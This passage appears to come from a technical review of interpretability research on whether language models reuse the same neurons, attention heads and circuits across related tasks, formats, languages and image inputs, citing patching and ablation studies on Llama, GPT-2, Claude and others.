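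Other work supports parts of the claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied the part of a Qwen model where each token uses only a few groups of neurons, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations raised the model's error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the rest, though some were truly polysemantic.

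There is also a theoretical reason to expect less superposition in neurons than elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, draws on toy models of computation in superposition to argue that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worth it. Linsefors therefore expects superposition in the residual stream, which needs much more compression, but not in the MLP neurons of well-trained models that are close to full capacity. If that is right, the example of three features in two dimensions describes the residual stream better than it describes neurons.

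The finding about weak activations holds less well in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in error to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These measurements don't test whether each neuron has one job, but they show how easily neurons can overlap by chance. Two random sets that each contain 21.5% of a model's neurons have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.12.

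Even a neuron with one clear function can serve two separate computations. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. In one example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

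The neuron does the same thing in both cases because every MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares this to a steering vector that the context switches on. But knowing who wrote a Gospel doesn't help a model name a piece of software. The model uses the same step to produce the name for both facts, though it may use separate steps to decide when to produce it.

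Single-purpose neurons could also explain the low consistency that Li and Subramani found. If one neuron is for the Titanic and another for Colorado, two questions on the same science test should use different neurons because they involve different facts. The 3.9% consistency would then mean only that "answering science questions" is too broad to count as one task, and neurons could still be a good unit of analysis. Comparisons of whole MLP blocks would still be flawed, because each block groups thousands of neurons with different jobs.

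### Tests for reuse, from weakest to strongest

Shared units are the weakest evidence that two tasks reuse one circuit. This evidence is stronger if the overlap is well above chance, higher than the overlap between unrelated tasks, and close to the overlap between circuits found in repeated searches for a single task. Even then, the units may do a different job in each task. Low overlap is equally weak evidence of duplication if the network has several routes for the same signal.

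Shared damage is stronger evidence of reuse than overlap. If sums and questions about months use the same adder, ablating the units found for sums should impair performance on the month questions more than ablating random units does, and should leave unrelated tasks mostly intact. This result would rule out components that every task needs. The two tasks could still use separate adders in superposition on the same neurons, or share only a component outside the adder, such as one that represents "6" as a number in both questions.

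Interchangeable activations are still stronger evidence of reuse, because they test what information the units carry. If both tasks use the same adder, patching activations from a plain sum into a question about months should produce the matching month. This would not happen if two unrelated features merely occupied the same neurons. Two separate adders could still pass this test if they represent their results in the same form. Patching the adder's intermediate steps rules out some of these cases, but separate adders could still pass if they work in the same way.

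The strongest test is to change the weights for one task and predict what happens to the other. Suppose a researcher trains the proposed adder only on plain sums until the model answers 15 to "6 + 8 =". If the model uses the same weights for months, it should now answer that six months after August is March. With a separate month adder, it would still answer February, and general damage would be unlikely to produce March in particular. The change must stay inside the adder, because altering a later component that takes 14 as input could shift both answers even if the model has two adders. If the answer remains February, the researcher still has to check that the training altered the adder and did not only add an exception for prompts with a plus sign.

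## Evidence from different tasks in one language model

The question about six months after August comes from an experiment by Feucht, Haklay and their co-authors. They gave Llama-3.1-8B four tasks: ordinary sums, and questions about which month, weekday or hour comes a given number of steps after another. They found that the model uses the same small set of neurons to add in all four tasks.

Language models represent the months as points around a circle, and small transformers trained on modular addition also compute with circles. This gave the researchers reason to expect that Llama might move around its circle of months instead of adding.

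### Where Llama forms the sum

The researchers first searched for the layer in which the two inputs become one answer. They used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which few directions in the residual stream hold a piece of information, such as the starting month. If these directions are the columns of a matrix *R*, the patch replaces only the part of the activation that lies along them:

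patched activation = *h* + *RR*ᵀ(*h*′ − *h*).

Here *h* is the activation from the prompt the model is answering, and *h*′ is the activation from another prompt. The search adjusts *R* until the patch has the predicted effect. For example, patching the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December, because the model should now compute two months after October. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and the search used eight of them for months.

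The model combines the two inputs in the MLP block of layer 18, at the last position of the prompt. Just before that block, patching succeeded in 93% of tests for the starting month and 97.5% for the number of months. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while patching the answer succeeded in 85% of tests. Separate searches using weekdays, hours and plain sums led to the same layer.

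Llama does represent the months as a circle, but not where it does this calculation. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find the circle at the last position until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined its inputs.

### Patching between months and sums

A search for directions might find some that change the answer in one task but are not part of the model's usual method. Patching between tasks is a stricter test, because the researchers fitted the directions to each task separately.

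They first patched sums into questions about months, weekdays and hours. Patches at layer 18 produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three tasks. For months, the success rate was close to the model's ordinary accuracy on comparable questions.

In the other direction, from months into sums, the model printed either the predicted total or a number exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, in over 60% of cases. The extra hundred may appear because sums of months are always small, so the patch carries no information about the hundreds. The patch never made the model print a month. It also preserved the difference between 9 and 21. Both totals lead to September, so a circuit that only stepped around a circle of twelve would have lost that difference.

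The evidence for weekdays is less consistent. Patching a weekday question into a sum gave numbers that were four too high, as if Monday were day 5. The same shift predicted the results of patching in the other direction reasonably well, but a later experiment worked best with Saturday as day 0. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

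The model represents a sum as a set of angles. On a circle with period *T*, the number *n* sits at the angle 2π*n*/*T*, which gives the remainder after dividing *n* by *T*. For example, 14 has a remainder of 0 for period 2, 4 for periods 5 and 10, and 14 for period 20. The researchers trained linear probes on plain sums to read the sine and cosine of these angles, called Fourier features, and found strong signals for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

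Short periods help distinguish neighbouring numbers. On the circle with period 100, 14 and 15 are 3.6 degrees apart, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. When Feucht and colleagues ablated two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

The periods suit decimal arithmetic rather than a twelve-month calendar. The researchers could also use probes trained only on sums to steer the model's answers on the other tasks. For example, the answer to "Four months after March" is July, month 7, so setting the angles to those for 6 should change the answer to June. This worked on average, but the researchers had to amplify the angles' signal tenfold, and on some prompts it largely failed. The Fourier features in layer 18 therefore help determine the answer, but later layers also use other information.

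To find the neurons responsible, they looked for those in layer 18 whose output lies mostly along the directions for the answer. For plain sums they found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP block. For months they found 16, all among the 28, so the Jaccard index for the two sets is 0.57. Some of the other 12 neurons have long periods, which matter only for larger sums.

The table shows accuracy in percent when the researchers changed these neurons. In the column "only these kept", they set every other neuron in the layer's MLP block to zero. The rows for months, weekdays and hours cover shifts of up to one full cycle.

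| Task | Intact | 28 neurons zeroed | Signs reversed | Only these kept | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 95 | 24 | 3 | 86 | 0.5 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 15 | 78 | 8 |
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 20 | 90 | 14 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 16 | 81 | 4 |

These results meet the standard of shared damage, and the patches meet the stricter standard of interchangeable activations. But the researchers selected the neurons by where they write their output, so the overlap could come from a shared output format. How the neurons respond to their inputs is better evidence of a common adder. One neuron with period 10 responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June, and seventeen hours after 16:00, where both numbers are ten higher than in the first example.

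The match is not complete. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons take the starting hour mainly through one sum and the shift mainly through the other, whereas in plain addition every neuron takes both numbers through both sums. The numbers may reach the adder in different ways in the two tasks. The ablations also cover only addition tasks and rewordings of them, so some of these neurons may have other functions too.

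Feucht and colleagues studied only forward shifts in a single model. By contrast, Desai and Pendharkar found little overlap between the circuits for such tasks in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although activations from one circuit could repair another.

### The price of a shared adder

An adder for ordinary numbers does not wrap around after 12, so the model has to convert 14 to 2 afterwards. Llama often fails at this step. It answered every question about months correctly when the total was 12 or less, but its accuracy fell to 68% for totals from 13 to 24 and to 31% for totals from 25 to 36.

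In many of these failures, the model added correctly and made its error at a later step. For "twenty months after October", the total is 30 (10 + 20) and the answer is June. When the researchers patched activations from wrongly answered month questions into plain sums, the model gave the correct total in 63% of cases.

Stepping around a circle would avoid this problem, because going from December to January is a step like any other. By sharing the adder, the model doesn't need a second addition circuit, but it does need a conversion that a dedicated circuit would not. Nobody has shown that a dedicated circuit would have been more accurate. Text seldom mentions twenty months after October, so a dedicated circuit would have had few examples to learn from and might also have failed.

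Llama also has no reliable circuit for remainders that it could reuse here. It does badly on explicit problems such as "(6 + 8) mod 12", worse than on the equivalent questions about months. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model converts totals, so months, weekdays and hours may each have their own conversion circuit.

### Two tasks that copy a word

In an earlier case, both tasks require selecting a word from the prompt. In indirect-object identification, the model outputs the name of the person who receives something, as in the sentence where John gives a drink to Mary. In the coloured-objects task, the prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must output the colour of the pencil. Merullo and colleagues found a 78% overlap in the attention heads used for these two tasks in GPT-2 Medium.

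Both circuits begin with heads that detect a repeated word, "John" in one task and "pencil" in the other, and end with mover heads, which copy whatever word they attend to. The circuits differ in the steps between. In the name task, three inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from "John", which leaves "Mary". In the colour task, three other heads pass on which object the question is about, which steers the mover heads towards that object's colour.

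GPT-2 Medium always ranked the right name higher, but it picked the right colour only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three colours. The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over both right and wrong colours. A negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever word it attends to, was almost inactive in that task.

Merullo and colleagues forced these four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7% and introduced no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover. The researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend, so these results do not mean that the model could have corrected itself.

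In the repair, the inhibition heads are better evidence of reuse than the negative mover. The negative mover directly lowers the score of the wrong colours, which would help with or without a common circuit. The inhibition heads worked mostly through the mover heads, which attended less to the wrong colours after the intervention and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. This effect was expected from the circuit for names. The connection between inhibition and copying therefore works in both tasks, which overlap alone could not show, although nobody exchanged activations between the tasks.

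The overlap is also well above what Merullo and colleagues found for less similar tasks. They traced one circuit for choosing a plausible end year for an event and another for naming a country's capital. Only 22% of the end-year circuit and 25% of the capitals circuit also appeared in the circuit for colours. However, the capitals circuit shared four of its seven mover heads with both copying tasks, which makes sense if those heads fetch and copy information in general.

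### What later work adds about shared heads

Even in the original study, the overlap was inconsistent in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for each task and found five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of XL's top heads for names still acted as mover heads in the colour task, but other heads mattered more there. A larger network may have more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks could use the same method with different weights, which would be duplication by the definition of circuit reuse.

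Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, found heads in Pythia-410M that matter for two quite different inputs. They gave the model long strings of the letters B and C and measured how the proportions of the letters changed its preference between "yes" and "no". They then ablated the eight heads most responsible for this effect while the model judged which of two claims had more written reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they ablated random sets of heads from the same layers. Both tasks rely on these heads, but both also ended in "yes" or "no", so the heads may help choose between those words rather than weigh evidence.

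*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) cautions that a shared head may often produce distinct outputs for different tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, examined this by giving models the same facts about which points in a small network are connected and changing only the question.

Researchers switched Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B from reading one fact to reading another by adding a vector to the activations in an early layer, without changing the written question. The same later heads then responded to the other fact, but their effects on one another changed. The researchers measured how changing one head altered a later head, and used these measurements to predict the effect of a new change. The prediction error was lower with measurements from the current task than with an average over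 both tasks, by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen.

This is consistent with reuse, because a head that retrieves whichever fact the question requires should respond to different facts, just as an adder should respond to different numbers. But it makes a shared head weaker evidence of a shared circuit, since a connection measured in one task may be weaker, or even reversed, in another.

### General-purpose heads

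Some heads are clearly reused across many tasks. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared in a text, the head helps the model continue "Mrs" with "Dursley". Olsson and colleagues described these heads in 2022 and linked them to language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium's circuits for names, colours and end years share some induction heads.

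In 2023, Gould and colleagues described successor heads, attention heads that map an item in a familiar order to the next one, such as Monday to Tuesday or 2 to 3. A successor head is close to an adder shared across tasks, but it can only add one.

Both kinds of head show that many tasks can use the same operation. These operations fit within one or two layers and work on whatever words the prompt contains, so few tasks need special circuitry to use them. The addition and copying studies add new evidence because they examine circuits of several steps, which are harder to share.

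### Are language and arithmetic separate?

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* compares ten tasks in five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, to study how a model divides its work between broad abilities. The researchers defined each task's circuit as the 2.5% of connections that mattered most. They then tested each circuit on every task by measuring how much of the gap between corrupted and normal performance it recovered, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

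In Llama, the circuit for sums recovered 0.58 on sums but only 0.05 on naming a category, such as "flower" for roses, and −0.01 on choosing between "he" and "she". The researchers conclude that linguistic and arithmetic circuits are largely separate.

The separation is weaker in the other direction. Llama's circuit for naming categories recovered 0.34 on sums, more than half of what the arithmetic circuit achieved. In Qwen3-8B, the category circuit recovered 0.29 and the arithmetic circuit 0.60. Some connections in the linguistic circuits evidently help with arithmetic too. The researchers warn that a few important connections may support several tasks, so circuits with low overlap are not necessarily independent.

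Separate circuits for these abilities would not be evidence of duplication, because choosing "she" and adding 6 to 8 are different computations. Finding duplication requires comparing tasks that need the same computation.

Two tasks in the study both require working out which items belong together. In one, the model had to pick out the part of an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5" that one calculates first. In the other, it had to pick out the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence such as "many students study". Yet Llama's circuit for expressions recovered only 0.26 on sentences, where the sentence circuit recovered 0.75. On expressions, the sentence circuit recovered 0.12, while the expression circuit recovered 0.51.

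This is duplication if both circuits work out structure in the same way, but they may not. The circuit for picking out the first term recovered only 0.29 on the sums, which suggests that Llama does not calculate by first working out the structure of an expression. It may instead use a different shortcut for each of the two tasks.

### Neurons grouped by ability

A larger study found a similar division among single neurons. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They sorted the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, based on the networks neuroscientists identified in the human brain. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of MLP neurons mattered most.

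These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.1% at most, so even tasks in different domains share more neurons than expected by chance. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by overlap alone, they largely recovered the four domains.

They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with those from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in different domains. The effect was largest for formal reasoning, at 32.0% within the domain and 3.0% outside it, compared with 7.9% and 2.0% for social reasoning. These results pass the test of shared damage, with unrelated tasks as a control.

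Tasks in one domain also use similar words, which could make their neurons overlap even if the tasks share no reasoning. But in GPT-2, which could not solve the reasoning problems, neuron overlap separated only language from the rest, not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. Han and colleagues also found that neuron overlap carried information beyond the similarity of the prompts.

It is less clear what the tasks in a domain share. The formal reasoning domain includes nine arithmetic tasks, some of which present the same problems in digits and in words, as well as predicting the output of short programs that do arithmetic. High overlap among these tasks could mean that they share a circuit for addition, or only that they share neurons that help output numbers. Averaging overlap across the domain cannot distinguish between these explanations.

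Han and colleagues suggest that models keep abilities apart because mixing them would cause interference, both when the model uses several at once and when training changes one of them. This fits the earlier argument that shared circuits need some way to keep tasks apart. However, they proposed this explanation after the fact and did not test it by varying interference during training.

### Experiments that would settle the dispute

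Llama uses common machinery for sums and months, and GPT-2 Medium uses much of one copying circuit for names and colours. These results show that reuse happens, but they give little evidence of how often, because both studies compared similar tasks. Merullo and colleagues chose the coloured-objects task because it seemed to need the same strategy as the task with names, and Feucht and colleagues chose tasks that all involve addition.

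A fairer survey would choose its task pairs in advance. Half the pairs would need the same computation and half would not, with the same kinds of input and output in both halves. If models usually reuse circuits, activations should be interchangeable between the two tasks in most of the pairs that need the same computation and in few of the others. Running the survey on models of several sizes would show whether the loss of overlap from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-2 XL is part of a general trend.

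The evidence on Llama's adder still lacks a test that changes the weights. A researcher could retrain only the two neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified as tracking odd and even totals, using plain sums whose given answers have the wrong parity, and then ask the model about months. If both tasks use those weights, the model's answers should shift to neighbouring months. Retraining the two neurons with period 100, which matter only for plain sums, should change the answers to large sums but not the answers about months.

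## Evidence from one task in several formats, languages and media

Questions about months and plain sums ask different things and need different answers. "6 + 8 =" and "six plus eight equals" are the same problem in different notation, so a shared addition circuit should be easier to find for these two. Almost anyone who can solve one can solve the other, but language models can often solve only one.

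### Sums in digits and in words

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 2,000 addition and subtraction problems to 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each problem had two or three numbers of two or three digits. The researchers wrote it in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian number words.

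To find the circuit for each format, the researchers compared every problem with a version that swapped plus and minus, such as 44 + 22 with 44 − 22. They then estimated how much each MLP neuron, at the last position of the prompt, contributed to the model's preference for its answer to the original over its answer to the swapped version. They used the model's own answers, right or wrong, because a search based on correct answers could pick out a circuit that the model wasn't using. The 1% of neurons with the highest average contribution formed the circuit.

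| Format | Median accuracy | Jaccard index with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

These indices are low, but two random sets of this size would have an index of only about 0.005. An index of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in the English circuit also belong to the digit circuit. For Italian, the share is about an eighth. Models with more overlap did better in English (correlation 0.75) and Spanish (0.58). In Italian the correlation was 0.47, which could be chance with only 13 models.

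An average overlap can't explain why a model solves one sum in words and fails on the next, so de Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the digit circuit's neurons on each problem. This total, which they call the loading, estimates how much the model's preference depends on the digit circuit. Correct answers had higher loadings than wrong ones in every combination of model and format with at least 30 correct answers. Accuracy was close to zero at low loadings and rose at high ones, but the models still got many high-loading problems wrong.

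A low loading therefore predicts failure more reliably than a high loading predicts success. This makes sense if the digit circuit is necessary but only one step. The model also has to identify which number "forty-four" stands for, pass it to the adder and produce the answer, and any of these steps can fail while the adder works. The near-certain failure at low loadings is also evidence against a good second adder for number words, because such an adder would often give right answers without the digit circuit.

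The scores are approximations, so the researchers also patched activations directly. While a model read the swapped problem, they replaced the activations of the digit circuit's neurons with those from the original problem. The more this restored the model's preference for the original answer, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much stronger than for random neurons.

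In Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues built a circuit for each format from a sample in which 80% of the answers were correct. Each circuit predicted accuracy in every other format, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53. A circuit built only from wrong answers in the digit format predicted little.

In the same model, loading explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness in English, about as much as the model's uncertainty about its next token (11.9%). In Spanish, loading explained much less than uncertainty did (5.3% against 20.4%). The researchers did not work out what the neurons compute, so some may help to output numbers rather than to add.

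### Sums in symbols, code and word problems

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found much more sharing. They gave three Llama 3 models problems in the four basic operations, written as symbols, Python code and word problems. Every answer was a number below 1,000, which these models write as a single token. Using only problems that the model had solved, they looked for important neurons at the last position and in the later layers (from layer 16 of 32 in the largest model).

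The circuits for the three formats overlapped most when they contained 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Larger circuits overlapped less because the lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. Naganna and colleagues then kept only the neurons common to all three formats and set the other MLP neurons in those layers to their average activations. This preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction when the circuits had roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Ablating the common neurons quickly destroyed that performance, while ablating random neurons had little effect. Both tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so they examined only the last stage of the calculation.

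Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model had solved as code or in words but failed in symbols, and copied the common neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. In the largest model, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that the failures come mostly from wrong activations in a common circuit, not from separate circuits.

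The repair doesn't fully support that conclusion. In the largest model, a simple classifier could read the answer at the last position from about layer 19 onwards, and the patched neurons were in layers 16 and above. The patch may therefore have copied in a finished answer from a correct run, and that could also work if the model had separate adders.

The patterns that activate the neurons are better evidence. The researchers labelled each common neuron by these patterns, such as results in a certain range or with a certain remainder. For addition in the largest model, 53.9% of the labelled neurons had exactly the same types of pattern in all three formats, compared with about 5% when the labels were randomly shuffled. The average across all four operations was only 30.6%, though most of the other neurons matched in part.

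A model may use its addition circuit on text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In its 2025 circuit-tracing work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found a feature that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. The same feature is active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is the volume number plus 1959, so the correct answer is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. These results are consistent with the model using the same addition step in both tasks.

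### How far the arithmetic results agree

The choice of models explains little of the difference between the two studies of arithmetic. De Varda and colleagues' 13 models include two of the three Llama models that Naganna and colleagues used, and in all 13 the overlap with the digit circuit was highest for English.

The choice of problems probably matters more. The Italian circuit comes mostly from problems the model got wrong, and the model tends to use the digit circuit less on those problems. Naganna and colleagues excluded wrong answers when they searched for neurons. Their formats were also more alike at the end of the prompt, because the next token was always a number of the same form.

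Circuit size also affects overlap. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so a 1% circuit contains about 4,600. In Naganna and colleagues' largest model, overlap peaked at 800 to 1,600 neurons in total and then declined, probably because larger circuits include more neurons that serve only one format.

A Jaccard index counts all selected neurons equally, while an intervention measures their effect on the model's output. A small shared core can account for most of that effect even if the circuits around it differ. Both sets of results are compatible with one late-stage adder that every format can use but that problems written in number words often fail to activate. Researchers could test this by recalculating the overlap for Spanish and Italian using only the problems the model solved. If the overlap stayed low, separate circuits would become a better explanation.

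### The same question about text and images

The input for a task changes more between text and images than between two text formats or languages. In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder turns patches of a picture into vectors, which pass through the language model alongside the vectors for words. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared circuits for text and images in three such models, Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They used five tasks: counting objects, arithmetic, locating an object in a scene, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging sentiment. In the counting task, for example, the model was given either a list of objects or a picture of them.

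For each version, the researchers took the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components. The researchers then divided each circuit by position in the prompt and corrected for chance overlap. The parts that process the list or picture barely overlapped. The parts that process the question overlapped by 12%, although the wording was nearly the same, and the parts that produce the answer overlapped by 38%.

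Parts of the text and image circuits that overlapped little could still perform the same function. Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts between the two circuits and found that the circuits still worked well when the swapped part was the one that processes the question or the one that produces the answer. When they swapped the parts that process the list or picture, performance fell to the level of a random replacement.

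The researchers interpret the successful swaps as a sign that different components perform similar functions. The swaps could also succeed because the few components that both circuits share, which a swap leaves in place, might account for most of the performance. Swapping only the components that differ would distinguish these explanations. If the circuit still worked, the low overlap would partly reflect redundancy, as in the phantom specialisation that Bayat Makou and colleagues described.

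An image's vectors gradually come to resemble the vectors for the matching text, but only in the later layers, after the model has already moved much of the needed information to the question's positions. To correct for this delay, Nikankin and colleagues ran the model once, recorded the image vectors in a later layer, and ran it again with those vectors in place of the ones in an earlier layer.

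This raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32% of the gap with text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen on factual recall to 17.8 points for Pixtral on sentiment. These figures use the best of many layer combinations, which favours the method. The extra processing might also help by itself, but the same treatment of text prompts produced a smaller gain in about 79% of cases.

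The repair adds no new weights. As with the looped transformers, the model seems to have layers that could serve both versions of a task, but the representation of the image reaches a suitable form too late for those layers to use it. The remaining two thirds of the gap may have other causes.

Text can also change how a model processes an image. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, put the question before the image and found a direction in the image's activations that marks the objects relevant to the question. Adding this direction to a different object's activations often changed the answer. A direction found in one task usually worked in the other two, though the direction from spatial questions worked poorly for counting. Tasks on images can therefore share a signal for which objects are relevant, even if a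 model processes pictures and text separately.

### Features shared across languages

Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and used circuit tracing to identify the features behind each answer. Of the 27 features in the groups that seemed independent of language, 20 were active in all three languages. Only ten were influential enough to appear in the simplified circuit for every language.

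Interventions gave stronger evidence. When the researchers suppressed the features for "opposite" and activated features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language, and replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer. To get synonyms, however, the researchers had to raise the synonym features to six times their natural strength, so the circuit they found is probably incomplete.

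Anthropic measured sharing more broadly by comparing the features active on paragraphs and their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and small in the first and last layers, which process particular input and output words. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The difference between the models was most noticeable for language pairs with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

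This result is often taken as a reason to expect more reuse in larger models, but it comes from one comparison of two models. The features come from a second network trained to imitate each model's MLP blocks, so the result may partly depend on how well that network imitated each model. In Haiku, features for meanings also often have stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages.

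Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found the same arrangement in Llama-3.2-1B, with shared middle layers between more language-specific ones. They also studied why models with shared features still do worse in languages other than English. In their own small models, the features in the middle and late layers were weaker for those languages. Tokenizers biased towards English also split words in those languages into fragments, which the early layers had to reassemble. A shared circuit can therefore work less well in one language because its input is poor and its result is harder to turn into output.

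### Grammar in different languages

Whether languages share a circuit also depends on whether they need the same computation. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) tested this with verb endings in 29 languages and five model families. Spanish verbs change form depending on who is acting, but Chinese verbs do not. The researchers patched attention heads between prompts with different subjects and compared which heads mattered in each language.

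Similar attention heads handled languages that change verb endings, and the similarity was highest when the test isolated the choice between two endings. The heads were less similar for languages without such endings. English fell in between, and the heads for its third-person forms, such as "walks", were more like those for languages with many endings than the heads for its unchanged forms were. Because words and scripts vary so much across these languages, this suggests that the choice of heads depends on the grammatical operation and not just on how the text looks. The heads common to two languages also attended to similar parts of the prompt.

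*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) applied distributed alignment search, the method that located Llama's sums, to three grammatical constructions in 15 languages. A direction that controlled a construction in one language usually controlled it in others too, and it transferred better between languages with more similar syntax.

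The researchers had expected smaller models to share more because they have less room for separate circuits, but they found no overall effect of size. This result does not support the idea that limited capacity forces sharing. It is also weak evidence against Anthropic's result, because the four models had only 1 to 3.4 billion parameters and a common direction does not prove that languages share weights.

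### Facts known in one language but not another

If models store facts in a form independent of language, a fact learned in Hindi should be available in Hebrew. *ECLeKTic* (2025) tests this with questions based on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used these questions to test Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and DeepSeek-R1. All five did worse when the question was not in the language of the article.

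A model might lack the fact in the second language, or it might have access to it but answer less reliably. Asking the same question repeatedly can help distinguish these cases. In Hindi, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that the organisation Kreeda Bharti dates from 1992. In other languages its answers varied more but centred on about the same year. If the model had no access to the fact in those languages, its answers should not have centred there.

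Piratla and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and compared the combined answers across languages. They estimate that for 90 to 95% of questions in *ECLeKTic* and in a second test that mixes languages, any difference between languages is due to noise rather than missing knowledge. Combining answers improved transfer between languages by up to 12 percentage points. However, the estimate covers all questions, including those that a model answers equally well in both languages, so missing knowledge could explain more than 5 to 10% of the gap between languages.

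Other work finds that models store facts they have trouble recalling. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that exploring a question in several languages before answering improved recall in every model tested. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) finds failures both when the model retrieves the fact and when it translates the answer into the language of the question. Adding vectors that strengthen existing pathways reduced both kinds of failure, which is consistent with some of the necessary connections being present but weak.

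The gap extends beyond stored facts. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), five models answered questions about a passage in the prompt, and all five did worse when the passage was in another language. The most common change was from a correct answer to an incomplete one. The problem also persists in larger models. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that the inconsistencies have moved to new tasks as models improved, and that they are more common for rarer facts.

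Training experiments suggest a much stronger separation. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) found that for models pretrained on two languages, training on a fact in the other language helped only 0.9 to 5.9% as much as training on it in the language of the question. They used invented facts, which let them control how often each one appeared in each language. Nobody has that control over a deployed model's training data. A fact with a Wikipedia article in only one language may still appear on other web pages in several, so the model could have learned it more than once. Two separate copies would produce answers that centre on the same year, just as one shared copy would.

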